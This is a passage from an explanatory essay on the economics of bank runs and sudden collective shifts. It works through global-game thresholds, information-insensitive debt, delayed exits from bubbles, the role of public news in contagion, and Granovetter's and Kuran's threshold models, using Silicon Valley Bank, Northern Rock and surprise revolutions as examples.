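The result divides banks into three ranges. In the lowest range, a run is unavoidable, because a patient depositor would withdraw even if she knew that all the other patient depositors would wait. In the middle range, patient depositors run only because they expect each other to, which makes it a panic run. In the highest range, patient depositors wait.

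Diamond's bank illustrates how the bank's promise moves the boundaries. As before, a quarter of the depositors need their money early, and a dollar invested becomes $2, but now only if the investment succeeds. Goldstein and Pauzner's depositors are cautious, but to simplify the arithmetic, the depositors here care only about the average amount they expect to receive, and their errors are tiny. The table shows what happens at different chances of success.

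| Early payment promised | Unavoidable run | Panic run | No run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | Below 50% | Never | Above 50% |
| $1.05 | Below 53% | 53–66% | Above 66% |
| $1.10 | Below 57% | 57–80% | Above 80% |
| $1.15 | Below 61% | 61–95% | Above 95% |

When the bank promises $1.10 to anyone who withdraws early, and only the impatient depositors do so, each person who waits will get $1.93 if the investment succeeds. At a 57 per cent chance of success, waiting is worth $1.10 on average, the same as withdrawing. Below 57 per cent, even a depositor who is sure the other patient depositors will wait should withdraw.

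The upper boundary is an 80 per cent chance that the investment succeeds, where withdrawing and waiting are worth the same to the depositor at the cutoff. She thinks any number of withdrawals from 25 to 100 is equally likely. Averaged over those possibilities, withdrawing brings her $1.09, while waiting brings $1.37 if the investment succeeds.

A more generous early payment makes runs more likely. It gives a patient depositor more for leaving and less for staying, and it makes her expect more of the others to leave, because they face the same terms. In the table, raising the promise from $1.05 to $1.15 moves the boundary of the unavoidable range by only about 8 percentage points, but it moves the boundary between panic and calm by 29. If the bank promised more than about $1.17, these depositors would run even if success were nearly certain, so Diamond's $1.28 would be far too much to promise.

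If the bank promises exactly $1, runs happen only when the investment is worth less than a dollar on average, so stopping it early is the right decision. Goldstein and Pauzner show that a bank serving cautious depositors should usually promise somewhat more than that. The first few cents above $1 provide valuable insurance, and they cause additional runs only when the investment was barely worth keeping. The best promise is still lower than it would be if runs were impossible, and some panic runs still happen. The argument for promising more than $1 fails if the investment should be stopped early under too wide a range of conditions.

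In this model, unlike Peck and Shell's, the contract and the fundamentals determine the probability of a run, so a bank can weigh it when deciding what to promise. Researchers disagree about whether the best contract would still allow panic runs. In *On the Non-Optimality of a Diamond-Dybvig Contract in the Goldstein-Pauzner Environment*, Elamin calculated the best contract for the same setting and found that it might not be open to runs. He also found that a contract of Diamond and Dybvig's type is best only if depositors are not too afraid of ending up with nothing.

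### Weak banks can still suffer panic runs

In the middle range, the fundamentals decide whether there is a run, but only indirectly, through what depositors expect each other to do. Suppose a bank has promised $1.10 and its investment has a 70 per cent chance of success. A depositor who expected the others to wait would wait too, since waiting would be worth $1.35 on average. She withdraws because she infers from her own signal that the others have seen similar ones, and she expects people with such signals to withdraw.

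Goldstein and Pauzner describe the fundamentals as a device that coordinates depositors' beliefs. A sunspot could do the same in Diamond and Dybvig's model, but depositors would be free to ignore it. Depositors in Goldstein and Pauzner's model cannot ignore the fundamentals, because at the extremes the fundamentals alone make running or staying the right choice, and depositors in less extreme cases reason from what others would do there.

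This brings together two accounts of bank runs that economists had treated as rivals, one in which runs follow bad economic news and one in which depositors fail to coordinate. It also makes the historical evidence harder to interpret. In the table's third row, a bank with a 70 per cent chance of success has a run and a bank with a 90 per cent chance does not. The weaker bank's depositors would have stayed if they had expected each other to stay, but a historian comparing the two banks might conclude that panic played no part.

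Later work uses the same division. The Richmond Fed study of bank failures places the threshold for a run between two other points. A bank below the lower point is insolvent whatever its depositors do, and a bank above the upper point could survive even if they all ran. Panic runs bring down the banks between the lower point and the threshold. This range shrinks if other banks are ready to lend or if many depositors are slow to react.

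A run by everyone would close a bank between the threshold and the upper point, but no such run happens. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026) points out that these banks would be exposed to a self-fulfilling run if everyone knew the fundamentals exactly, but survive when depositors have private signals. In that model, the threshold rises when a bank has more debt or less cash, so fewer banks are safe.

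### How much depends on the private errors

Depositors can have private errors even if they all read the same published accounts, because they may interpret the accounts differently. Morris and Shin suggest understanding the errors this way. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* likewise describes the errors as a convenient way to relax common knowledge, and warns against taking them too literally.

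Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that games with many players and many possible actions also have a single outcome as the errors shrink towards zero, but which outcome it is may depend on how the errors are distributed. In the regime change game, where everyone has the same payoffs and only two choices, very small errors give the same threshold however they are distributed.

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026), which uses the model to study coups, cites a 2024 laboratory study by Frank Heinemann that found only limited support for the model's predictions about which outcome people choose. It also cites experiments from 2021 in which models of people who think only a few steps ahead often explained behaviour better. The exact figure of 1 − c is therefore less reliable than the general pattern that collapse is more likely when exit is easier or the institution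 is weaker.

The single outcome also depends on people seeing little of what others are doing. In *Observing Actions in Global Games*, Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2021) let players receive private information about each other's actions. There is still only one equilibrium when that information is poor, but several return when it is precise, as they can when public signals are strong enough or when people have repeated chances to act. More than one outcome may therefore be possible when depositors can see the queue at the bank.

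## Why can weakness go unnoticed for years?

The regime change game explains why a collapse can be sudden. But each player decides only once, so the game can't explain why a bank already below the threshold may stay open for months or years. Silicon Valley Bank was insolvent at market prices by the end of September 2022, but most of its depositors stayed until March 2023.

Economists have at least four explanations for such a delay. Depositors may never have looked into the bank's condition. They may each have doubts that nobody else can see. They may know that the bank is weak but stay because leaving early would cost them money. Or they may trust it because it has survived a scare before.

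### Nobody looks

Most people never investigate their bank, and they usually have no reason to. Suppose a firm owes its lenders $80 and has assets that will turn out to be worth either $90 or $110. The lenders get $80 in both cases, so they would gain nothing by finding out which it will be. The owners do have a reason to find out, because they will get either $10 or $30. Economists call debt information-insensitive when investigating the assets behind it would cost more than the investigator could gain.

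Dang, Gorton and Holmström argue in *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (2020) that this makes debt useful for trade. People hesitate to trade with someone who may know more than they do, but they can pass debt to each other freely if everyone is equally ignorant about it. The best backing for debt is other debt, because that gives people the least reason to investigate. A bank deposit is an example, since it is backed largely by mortgages and other loans.

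Bad public news can end this shared ignorance. If people learn that the firm's assets will be worth either $70 or $90, its lenders will get back either $70 or $80, and they may now profit from finding out which. People who fear dealing with someone better informed then trade less.

Gorton and Ordoñez (2012) used this idea in *Collateral Crises* to explain how danger can grow during a calm period. In their model, firms borrow from households to fund projects and offer land as collateral. Some of the land is worthless, and a lender can pay to check whether a particular piece is good.

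In their numerical example, a firm wants to borrow 7 units of money. There is a 92 per cent chance that its land is good, and a 40 per cent chance that its project will fail and leave the lender with a claim on the land. A lender who checks first avoids losing 7 units when the land is bad and the project also fails. On average, that saves her

0.08 × 0.4 × 7 = 0.224

A check costs 0.35, so she lends without one.

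At the start, everyone knows which pieces of land are good. In each period, about a tenth of the pieces take on a new quality at random, and nobody pays to find out what it is. After five periods people still know the quality of 59 per cent of the land, and after fifty they know almost none of it. The land is no worse on average, but it all looks alike, so firms with worthless land can borrow too. Lending and output rise without any lender behaving irrationally.

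If a shock makes a tenth of the good land worthless, the chance that an unchecked piece is good falls from 92 to 83 per cent. A check now saves a lender 0.48 on average, more than it costs, so lenders start checking and firms with bad land can no longer borrow. With these numbers, the shock reduces net output by about 10 per cent after five calm periods and by about 23 per cent after fifty. Output also falls to a lower level after the longer calm. A shock that ruined only 3 per cent of the good land would have no effect in either case, because checking would still cost more than it saved.

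Gorton and Ordoñez had the 2008 crisis in mind. They cite a calculation that, by February 2011, investors had lost only 0.17 per cent, or about $3 billion, on $1.9 trillion of top-rated bonds backed by risky American mortgages. Yet lenders had pulled $1.2 trillion out of the repo market, in which banks borrow against bonds, usually overnight. Bernanke testified that 12 of the 13 most important American financial institutions had been at risk of failing within a week or two.

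This comparison probably understates the shock. It leaves out the lower-rated bonds, which took the first losses on the same mortgages, and it counts losses after governments had intervened. But it supports the main point that lenders reacted both to losses they had already suffered and to what they might find if they looked.

More checks during the calm would reduce the eventual fall, but they cost money and prevent some firms from borrowing. Gorton and Ordoñez conclude that a government that cared about future generations would want more checks than lenders choose to make, though not always enough to rule out a crisis.

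### Many private doubts

People may also have doubts about a bank but carry on as usual. Caplin and Leahy (1994) model this behaviour in *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact*. At first people stick to their routines, so what each has learned stays private. Eventually a few learn enough to change what they do, which reveals their information to everyone else, who then react. Caplin and Leahy apply the model to investment in an industry, and outline how it would apply to bank runs and political upheavals.

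An invented example shows how long the first stage can last. Suppose a bank has 1,000 depositors, and each initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is weak. Every three months, each depositor gets one private sign of the bank's health, such as a remark from an employee. The sign is bad 60 per cent of the time if the bank is weak and 40 per cent of the time if it is sound. Moving an account is a nuisance, so a depositor leaves only once she thinks the bank is more likely to be weak than sound.

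One bad sign raises her estimate from 10 to 14 per cent. Even five in a row raise it to only 46 per cent, so nobody leaves in the first fifteen months, whether the bank is weak or sound. A sixth raises it to 56 per cent. After six signs, about 47 of the 1,000 depositors at a weak bank will have had only bad ones and will leave, compared with about four at a sound bank.

The other depositors can now tell which kind of bank they have. A typical depositor at the weak bank has seen four bad signs and two good ones, so she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is weak. When she sees 47 people leave in the same week, she becomes almost certain, although the bank's assets have not changed that week. If the depositors had pooled their signs after the first three months, they would have counted about 600 bad ones, compared with the 400 expected at a sound bank, and could have left more than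 a year earlier.

For the first fifteen months, a weak bank and a sound one look the same from outside, so the calm is no evidence either way. But if only four people have left after eighteen months, that is very good evidence that the bank is sound. After a weak bank fails, hundreds of people can truthfully say they had been worried about it, which may be the "wisdom after the fact" in the article's title.

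This explanation requires the other depositors to notice when the first ones leave. If they couldn't, people would leave gradually as their own evidence mounted, rather than suddenly changing their minds.

### Knowing and waiting

Even people who are sure about a weakness may have reason to wait. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models professional traders who know that share prices are too high and could bring them down by selling together. Each would rather hold shares while prices rise and sell just before the crash. Abreu and Brunnermeier suggest that their model could also apply to bank runs.

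One of their examples is Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund for George Soros during the internet boom. He knew that technology shares were overvalued but kept them because he expected the boom to last longer. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, meaning the last inning of a baseball game. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. The Tiger fund, which had refused to buy technology shares, closed because its returns could not keep up.

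Traders find it hard to time their exit because they discover the problem at different times and do not know whether they are early or late. Suppose shares become overpriced at some date, and traders notice one after another over the following 12 months. The price collapses once half of them have sold. Until then, shares earn 1 per cent a month more than cash. Anyone still holding shares when the price collapses loses 0.4 per cent of their value for each month since the overpricing began. For simplicity, assume that a trader who has just noticed thinks the overpricing is equally likely to have begun at any time in the past 12 months.

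With these numbers, each trader does best to sell nine months after she notices, if the others do the same. The first traders sell in month 9. By month 15, the half of traders who noticed in the first six months have sold, so the price falls by 6 per cent. The table shows the decision for a trader who has not yet seen a collapse.

| Months since she noticed | Collapse must come within | Chance of collapse in the next month | Average loss from staying another month |
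|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 months | 8% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 9 months | 11% | 0.7% |
| 9 | 6 months | 17% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 5 months | 20% | 1.2% |

Staying another month earns her an extra 1 per cent, so she should wait until the ninth month to sell. The risk of a collapse rises because each month without one rules out the earliest dates when the overpricing could have begun. For example, if the overpricing had begun a year before she noticed it, the price would have collapsed three months after she noticed.

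All the traders know about the overpricing by month 12, but the price holds for another three months. This could not happen if they all knew when the overpricing had begun. Everyone would plan to sell just before month 15, which would make the price collapse then, so everyone would plan to sell a little earlier, and so on back to the beginning. Levin (2006), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, a set of lecture notes on the article, explains that this reasoning fails because the overpricing never becomes common knowledge. In the example, the traders would not all know that everyone knew until month 24.

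The calm lasts longer if traders take longer to notice. If the discoveries were spread over 24 months instead of 12, the price would hold for 30 months and then fall by 12 per cent. Abreu and Brunnermeier show that if traders' views differ enough, the traders never bring the price down themselves, and it collapses only when the bubble reaches its maximum size.

People who bet on a fall have another reason to delay. In *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2002), traders pay for as long as they hold such a position, so those who bet too early can lose money even if they are right. Short sellers face this problem, including the one who warned about Silicon Valley Bank on Twitter.

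An ordinary depositor gains much less by waiting than a trader does in a boom. If a bank's failure would cost her 10 per cent of her deposit, and staying earns her an extra 0.1 per cent a month, she should leave once the chance of failure in the next month is above 1 per cent. Waiting makes more sense for a company that would lose a useful loan if it moved its money.

*Information Acquisition in Rumor Based Bank Runs* (He and Manela, 2012) applies similar reasoning to a solvent bank. A shortage of cash starts a rumour, and people who hear it look for more information. Some who find bad news still wait before withdrawing, so the run is gradual. A supervisor might therefore see withdrawals rise before such a bank failed, which would not happen in the example of private doubts.

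### Survival reassures

In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, a failed attack makes a bubble stronger for a while. If traders all sell in response to the same event and the price holds, they learn that fewer people had noticed the overpricing than they feared, and they buy back in. Angeletos and colleagues studied the same kind of reassurance in the regime change game. In their version, people can attack the status quo repeatedly, and its strength stays the same. Each period, everyone gets another private estimate of that strength. They cannot see how many people attacked, only whether the status quo survived.

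After a first attack fails, it is common knowledge that the status quo can survive if nobody attacks again. In the one-period game, people with very low estimates of the status quo's strength attack whatever they expect others to do, and this starts the chain of reasoning that leads to a single threshold. After a failed attack, even the most pessimistic person has no reason to attack alone, so it is always an equilibrium that nobody attacks.

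But this reassurance fades as people collect more private estimates and rely less on their original opinion and on what they learned from the failed attack. Eventually, enough of them may be confident that the status quo is only slightly stronger than it had to be to survive that attack, and a new one becomes possible.

The equations can be solved for a simple case. Suppose people attack if they think there is at least an even chance of a collapse. At first they expect that it would take about 100 per cent of them to bring the status quo down, with a standard deviation of 100 percentage points. Each new private estimate has a typical error of 100 percentage points too. In fact, an attack by 30 per cent would be enough.

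| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19% attack, and the status quo survives |
| 2 to 48 | No attack is possible |
| 49 | Either nobody attacks, or a large attack brings the status quo down |

The first attack would have succeeded if the required share had been about 22 per cent or less. Because it failed, no one attacks for the next 47 periods. In period 49, as many as 74 per cent may attack, although the status quo is no weaker than before and each person has received only one more estimate. Angeletos and colleagues call the two phases tranquillity and distress. A small change in information can move people from one phase to the other, but an attack need not happen even during distress.

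If the required share were above 50 per cent, the status quo would survive in every equilibrium considered, though it might still face any number of attacks. Someone who knew its strength could therefore predict that it would survive, but not when the attacks would come. The weaker status quo in the example could fall in period 49, much later or never, because not attacking is always an equilibrium too.

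These cycles depend on people being optimistic at the start. If they are pessimistic enough, the first attack is so large that if the status quo survives it, no other attack follows. The calm may also be shorter if people can see how large the failed attack was, because an attack that nearly succeeded may encourage them to try again immediately.

The status quo's strength can also change, as a bank's usually does. If everyone can see the changes, a small deterioration can end the calm, and a large one can make an attack inevitable. If people cannot see the changes, the bank's survival of last year's attack is less reassuring, because it may have weakened since. For currencies, Angeletos and colleagues add that a central bank may be able to prolong the calm by raising interest rates, which makes an attack more expensive. But this may only postpone the crisis, because ever higher rates may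 be needed as speculators learn more.

### What an observer would see

Total deposits might look equally steady in all four cases. A confidential survey of depositors would distinguish the cases better than the total alone.

| Reason for the calm | What the survey would find | Other signs beforehand | How the calm ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks | Few people have an opinion | Lenders treat good and bad borrowers alike | Bad public news makes people look |
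| Private doubts | Many people are slightly worried | None until the first people leave | Others learn from the first departures |
| Knowing and waiting | Many people know and plan to leave | Some early exits | Enough of those who learned early leave |
| Survived attack | People trust the bank because of its record | An earlier attack that failed | An attack becomes possible, but its date is uncertain |

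Whether a long calm is evidence of strength depends on how likely a weak bank would have been to stay calm for that long. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives

odds of weakness after the calm = odds before × (chance of calm if weak ÷ chance of calm if sound)

If depositors at a weak bank are as likely to stay calm as depositors at a sound one, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and an observer can't use the calm to judge whether the bank is weak.

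Weakness can go unnoticed for years when nobody looks for it, until some news gives people a reason to. In Gorton and Ordoñez's model, a longer calm also means the next shock may do more damage. When people have private doubts, an observer can learn nothing from the calm until the point when the first depositors would have left a weak bank. In the invented example, the observer would ignore the first fifteen months and pay close attention to the eighteenth.

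When people know about a problem but wait to act, the absence of a collapse is evidence about when the problem began. A trader who has noticed the overpricing can infer only that it began fairly recently, and she has more reason to expect a collapse soon.

A failed attack is evidence of strength, because a weaker status quo would have fallen, but the quiet that follows adds no further evidence. In the example, the 47 periods from period 2 to period 48 are not 47 more tests, because they would be equally quiet whether the status quo would fall to an attack by 30 per cent of people or could withstand one by 90 per cent.

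Several of these explanations can apply to the same bank. At Silicon Valley Bank, many depositors had probably never looked at the losses. Others may have read the public warnings and stayed because nobody else seemed to be leaving. A supervisor could not have told from total deposits how many customers were in each group.

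## What makes everyone change their mind at once?

Private doubts about a bank can build up for years without causing a run. Before many depositors act on them in the same week, each usually has to learn something and also learn that the others know it. In Diamond's example, a false newspaper story can therefore start a run even among readers who know it is false.

His example of a bank with 100 depositors shows how few believers this takes. As before, 25 people need their money early, and the other 75 do better by waiting as long as no more than 31 of them withdraw. Suppose a newspaper wrongly reports that the bank is failing, and 20 of the 75 believe it. The other 55 know the report is wrong. If they could be sure that only those 20 would join the first 25 in withdrawing, they would all wait, because waiting would pay each of them $1.54 and withdrawing would pay $1.28.

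But nobody can count the believers. If 12 of the well-informed depositors overestimate how many believe the story and withdraw too, 57 people will withdraw in all, and waiting will pay only $1.26, so anyone who foresees this should also withdraw. The bank then fails because of a story that nearly three-quarters of its patient depositors knew was false. If each patient depositor had received the same report in a private letter, the 55 who knew it was false would have ignored it, and the bank would have survived.

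Diamond concludes that borrowing from many different lenders protects a bank only if those lenders do not all follow the same source of news.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, suffered a run in September 2007 after accurate news that officials hoped would reassure people. The bank got about three-quarters of its money from financial markets rather than savers, and those markets had largely stopped lending to it in August. On the evening of Thursday 13 September, the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The authorities confirmed this the next morning and said they considered the bank solvent. Savers queued outside its branches that day, on Saturday and again on Monday, and television showed the queues to people who had not yet joined them.

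Savers all learned at once, from news of the central bank's loan, that the bank had run short of cash. The loan itself should have made them safer, because it made it easier for the bank to pay its depositors. Deposit insurance at the time covered the first £2,000 of a person's savings in full and 90 per cent of the next £33,000, so anyone with more than £2,000 in the bank had something to lose by staying.

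Late on Monday, the finance minister, Alistair Darling, announced that the government would guarantee the bank's existing deposits, and the queues soon disappeared. His announcement was as public as the news that had started the run. The guarantee also gave savers a reason to stop caring what others did, so the episode can't show how much the publicity alone mattered.

Professional lenders caused the original shortage of cash by withdrawing weeks before the queues formed. Their withdrawal was less visible because it involved no queues that cameras could film.

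### The same news, in private and in public

The regime change game can measure how much difference publicity makes. As before, a bank's strength is the share of depositors who must withdraw to bring it down. Suppose depositors withdraw if they think the chance of collapse is at least even. Each has a private estimate of the bank's strength, with a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 percentage points. They have all read a public report that puts the strength at 50 per cent, with a typical error of 25 points. Both errors follow a bell curve. Under these assumptions, banks with a strength of up to 50 per cent fail.

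Now suppose the report's figure falls from 50 to 40 per cent. Depositors trust their own estimates much more than the report, so each lowers their estimate of the bank by only 1.4 points. What happens next depends on how they hear about the change.

| How depositors hear of the revision | Banks that fail | Share who withdraw from a bank with a strength of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| They do not hear of it | Strength up to 50% | 16% |
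| Each hears, but thinks nobody else has | Strength up to 51% | 20% |
| Everyone hears, and knows that everyone has | Strength up to 66% | 85% |

In the last two rows, every depositor has the same information about the bank. But when the revision is public, each depositor also expects the others to be slightly more willing to withdraw. Their withdrawals would bring down slightly stronger banks, so people with slightly higher estimates should withdraw too, which would bring down even stronger banks. The process stops at 66 per cent, and the bank with a strength of 60 per cent fails.

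Morris and Shin call this amplification the publicity multiplier. They suggest it explains why financial markets seem to overreact when the Federal Reserve announces something everyone already knew. It may also explain why a conference call with hundreds of investors moves markets more than separate calls that give the same information.

They also cite a test by Michael Chwe that uses the price of television advertising. An advertisement during the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, costs more per viewer than one seen by a smaller audience. Chwe found that companies paying this premium tended to sell things people prefer to buy if others do, such as computers and beer, rather than products like batteries. The pattern fits the theory, but it is only indirect evidence about how depositors behave.

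### When several outcomes return

With more accurate public news, the game can have more than one outcome again. Economists measure accuracy by precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the typical error. Let α be the precision of the public news and β the precision of the private estimates. The threshold θ\* must then satisfy

√β·Φ⁻¹(θ\*) − α(θ\* − y) = √(α + β)·Φ⁻¹(1 − c)

Here y is the strength that the public news suggests, and c is the cost of acting. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area under it to the left. The equation combines the two conditions from the simpler game, that just enough people act at the threshold and that a person at the cutoff is indifferent between acting and not acting.

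The left-hand side measures how safe the status quo looks to the person at the cutoff. A higher θ\* affects it in two ways. It takes a larger crowd to bring down a stronger status quo, so the cutoff must rise even further than the threshold, and the person at the cutoff has a more reassuring private estimate. This raises the first term by at least √(2π)·√β per unit of θ\*, because a standard bell curve is never higher than 1/√(2π). But the same public news looks worse when compared with a higher threshold, which takes away α per unit. If the reassurance always wins, only one threshold can solve the equation. The game therefore guarantees a single outcome only if

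α/√β ≤ √(2π) ≈ 2.51

Angeletos and colleagues state this condition for a shared starting opinion, which works the same way as public news. Guimarães and Morris (2005), in *Regime Change Global Games with Heterogeneous Players and Continuous Actions*, trace it to a 1999 working paper by Morris and Shin. When the ratio is above 2.51, the number of possible outcomes depends on the news. If the news is extremely bad, collapse is still the only possible outcome.

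Public news can make several outcomes possible again even when it is much less accurate than people's private information. If private estimates have a typical error of 10 points, this can happen once the typical public error falls below 20 points. If the private error is only 1 point, the limit is about 6. The limit depends on the ratio of the private error to the square of the public error, so if the public error halves, the private error must fall to a quarter of its size to keep that ratio the same.

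Suppose the report in the example still puts the bank's strength at 50 per cent, but its typical error is 15 points instead of 25. The threshold could now be about 2 per cent or about 98 per cent, with an unstable balance point between them. A bank whose true strength is 50 per cent could lose almost nobody or almost everybody, and the theory no longer determines which, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model.

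Seeing what others do can have the same effect. In a simple example from Grafenhofer and Kuhle, each person privately sees, with some error, how far the share of people acting exceeds the share needed. Several outcomes are possible when the typical error is below about 40 percentage points, so even a rough impression of the queue may be enough to make them possible.

Disagreement has the opposite effect. In *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013), people start with different opinions about the status quo. If those opinions have a standard deviation of more than about 40 points, only one outcome is possible, however accurate the private estimates are. When public news is as precise as each person's starting opinion, the required standard deviation doubles to about 80 points. Public news may therefore be most unsettling for depositors who already held similar opinions.

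### Similar information

Depositors can also receive similar information without a public announcement, for instance when a website recommends the same posts to like-minded people. A common account of Silicon Valley Bank's failure is that its depositors read the same things on Twitter and so reacted the same way. In *Similarity of Information in Games*, Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026) start from this account and show that more closely correlated information can make the largest possible run smaller.

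In one example, two depositors share a bank that may be strong, middling or weak, and each receives a good, middling or bad signal about it. In the largest possible run, a depositor stays only if her signal is good. This is an equilibrium only if a depositor with a middling signal is willing to run, which depends on how likely she thinks it is that the other depositor's signal is middling or bad.

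The table gives invented numbers for 100 occasions on which the bank is middling.

| Signals of the two depositors | Less correlated | More correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Both middling | 64 | 62 |
| One middling, one good | 16 | 18 |
| One middling, one bad | 16 | 18 |
| One good, one bad | 2 | 0 |
| Both good or both bad | 2 | 2 |

The signals in the right-hand column are more closely correlated, because the depositors never receive opposite ones. Each kind of signal is as common as before. But a depositor with a middling signal now faces someone with a good one in 9 of every 80 cases instead of 8, so she has slightly more reason to expect the other to stay. If she was only just willing to run before, she will now stay.

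Basak and colleagues propose calling information more similar only if each person, whatever signal she receives, thinks it more likely that others received the same one. They conclude that correlation is the wrong measure of this similarity. For bank runs, they use a looser definition that also counts signals close to her own.

When depositors have more similar information in this sense, the largest possible run grows and the smallest possible run shrinks. A regulator who expected the worst outcome would therefore want depositors' information to be less similar, while one who expected the best would want it to be more similar. The fact that depositors read the same posts could help explain how such a large run on Silicon Valley Bank was possible, but not why they ran instead of all staying.

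### A crisis somewhere else

News about one bank or country can also make people examine another, which economists call a wake-up call. *A Wake-Up Call Theory of Contagion* (Ahnert and Bertsch, 2021) models two regions that may share a hidden weakness. Investors in the second region see whether the first has a crisis, and can then pay to find out whether the weakness affects them. When the cost is in a middle range, they pay only if the first region has had a crisis.

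In this model, a crisis can spread even when investors look for a connection and find none. Suppose a hidden factor has a 72 per cent chance of adding 1 unit to the strength of both regions, a 24 per cent chance of subtracting 3 units, and a 4 per cent chance of making no difference, so its average effect is zero. Suppose also that the chance of a crisis in the first region is 2 per cent if the factor adds strength, 5 per cent if it makes no difference, and 30 per cent if it reduces strength.

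If the first region stays calm, investors in the second expect the factor to add about 0.2 units to their own region's strength, and they do not investigate. If the first region has a crisis, the chance that the factor is harmful jumps from 24 to 81 per cent, so they pay to find out. Even if they learn that the factor makes no difference and the other region's crisis has nothing to do with them, they no longer expect it to help. They therefore think their region is 0.2 units weaker than they would have thought if the other had stayed calm.

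The result holds only if crises are rare and the hidden factor is usually mildly helpful but occasionally very harmful. Ahnert and Bertsch cite studies in which currency crises spread more readily between countries with similar institutions. That fits a wake-up call, but it could also happen because those countries shared the same real weaknesses. Ahnert and Bertsch know of no evidence on whether investors look harder when two regions have more in common.

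Their model also implies that making information more expensive can reduce the number of crises, because fewer investors look for it. But more precise public information can encourage them to look.

### One rare success

A successful attack can also change people's minds about what is possible. Chen and Suen (2014), in *Falling Dominoes*, assume that people are unsure whether the world is tranquil, so that governments and currency pegs rarely fall, or frantic, so that they fall easily. The countries in their model have no economic links, and one country's strength is unrelated to another's. But people everywhere believe that the same rules apply to every country.

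In their main simulation, the world is tranquil and people are 99 per cent sure of it. Attacks succeed less than 1.5 per cent of the time, but then one succeeds.

| Successes in a row | Belief that the world is tranquil | Chance that the next attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | Under 1.5% |
| One | 78% | Over 13.5% |
| Two | 46% | 35% |

After the first success, people still think the world is probably tranquil, but the next attack is about nine times as likely to work. They are readier to attack because they think success is more likely and expect others to reason the same way. A government that expects a larger attack is also less likely to defend itself, which encourages people further.

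Confidence returns more slowly than it disappears. If the attack after the first success fails, belief in a tranquil world rises only from 78 to 87 per cent. A failure is about twice as likely in a tranquil world as in a frantic one, which makes it weak evidence compared with a rare success. On average, confidence eventually recovers in a tranquil world, but in the simulation the recovery was still incomplete after thirty countries.

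The effect depends on successful attacks being rare. When Chen and Suen changed the simulation so that half of all attacks succeeded, one success reduced belief in a tranquil world only from 99 to 98 per cent. Real currency crises are rare enough for the theory to apply. A study they cite found 77 crises in about 2,800 quarterly observations of twenty industrial economies between 1959 and 1993. It also found that a crisis in one country made an attack on another more likely.

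In a survey about the European currency crisis of 1992–93, 77 per cent of the market participants who answered said the crisis spread because markets had "tasted blood". Their answers fit the theory, although they may not remember what they believed before the crisis.

### A hundred people in a square

The depositors in these models have similar aims and differ mainly in what they know. People deciding whether to protest or voice an unpopular opinion also differ in how many others must act before they will. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, calls this number or share of others a person's threshold.

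He imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 joins in, which makes two rioters, so the person with a threshold of 2 joins as well. Eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the person whose threshold is 0 still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter suggests that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as "solid citizens" watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

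The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. If 60 per cent are rioting now, everyone with a threshold of 60 per cent or less will be rioting at the next step. The riot stops growing when r and F(r) are equal.

Small differences can also matter when thresholds are less neatly arranged. Granovetter considers a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. With a standard deviation of 12, the riot stops at about four people, but with a standard deviation of 13, almost everyone joins. Knowing the average threshold would not help anyone predict which outcome to expect.

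People in this model count those who have already joined and don't have to guess what others are thinking, so the process depends on their being able to see each other. In the bank models, depositors can all withdraw at once without seeing anyone else do so, because each expects the others to withdraw.

### Revolutions that surprised everyone

A government can also look secure because its opponents hide their views. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) calls it preference falsification when a person takes a different position in public from the one she would take in a secret ballot. She gains rewards or avoids punishment by publicly supporting the stronger side, but suffers from pretending. As the opposition seems to grow, people lose less by supporting it, and those who dislike the government most switch first.

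In Kuran's model, citizens do not expect to change the outcome by themselves, so each considers only what she personally gains or loses by speaking honestly. A government that most people dislike can therefore keep their public support for years, then lose it after an event that hardly matters in itself.

Granovetter's second crowd shows how small the event can be. Suppose only one person has protested against a government for years. Then a rise in the price of bread makes one of the two people with a threshold of 2 slightly angrier, and her threshold falls to 1. She joins the lone protester, and the other 98 follow, even though the price of bread has made them no angrier.

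Kuran gives three examples of revolutions surprising even leaders and diplomats. In early 1917, Lenin said in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would probably die before revolution came to Russia. Three days before the tsar fell, the British ambassador reported some disorders in the capital but "nothing serious". Louis XVI of France regarded the middle class as his strongest supporters before it led the revolt against him.

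In September 1977, sixteen months before the shah of Iran fled, a CIA study described his position as very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, said in public that the monarchy was about to collapse but told close associates that he doubted it. As late as December 1978, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April.

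All three revolutions looked inevitable afterwards. Kuran argues that a revolution brings hidden grievances into the open, so historians can easily find causes for it. They then overestimate what people could have known at the time, because those grievances were much harder to see before it was safe to express them.

He deliberately studied revolutions that nobody had expected and set aside gradual changes. His examples show that a government's support can vanish without warning, so they do not show how often hidden opposition leads to a revolution. They also do not prove that most people had already turned against the government in private, since some may have changed their minds during the revolution. People's later accounts cannot settle this, because once the opposition has won, those who sincerely supported the old government have good reason to deny it.

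## Do runs bring down sound banks?

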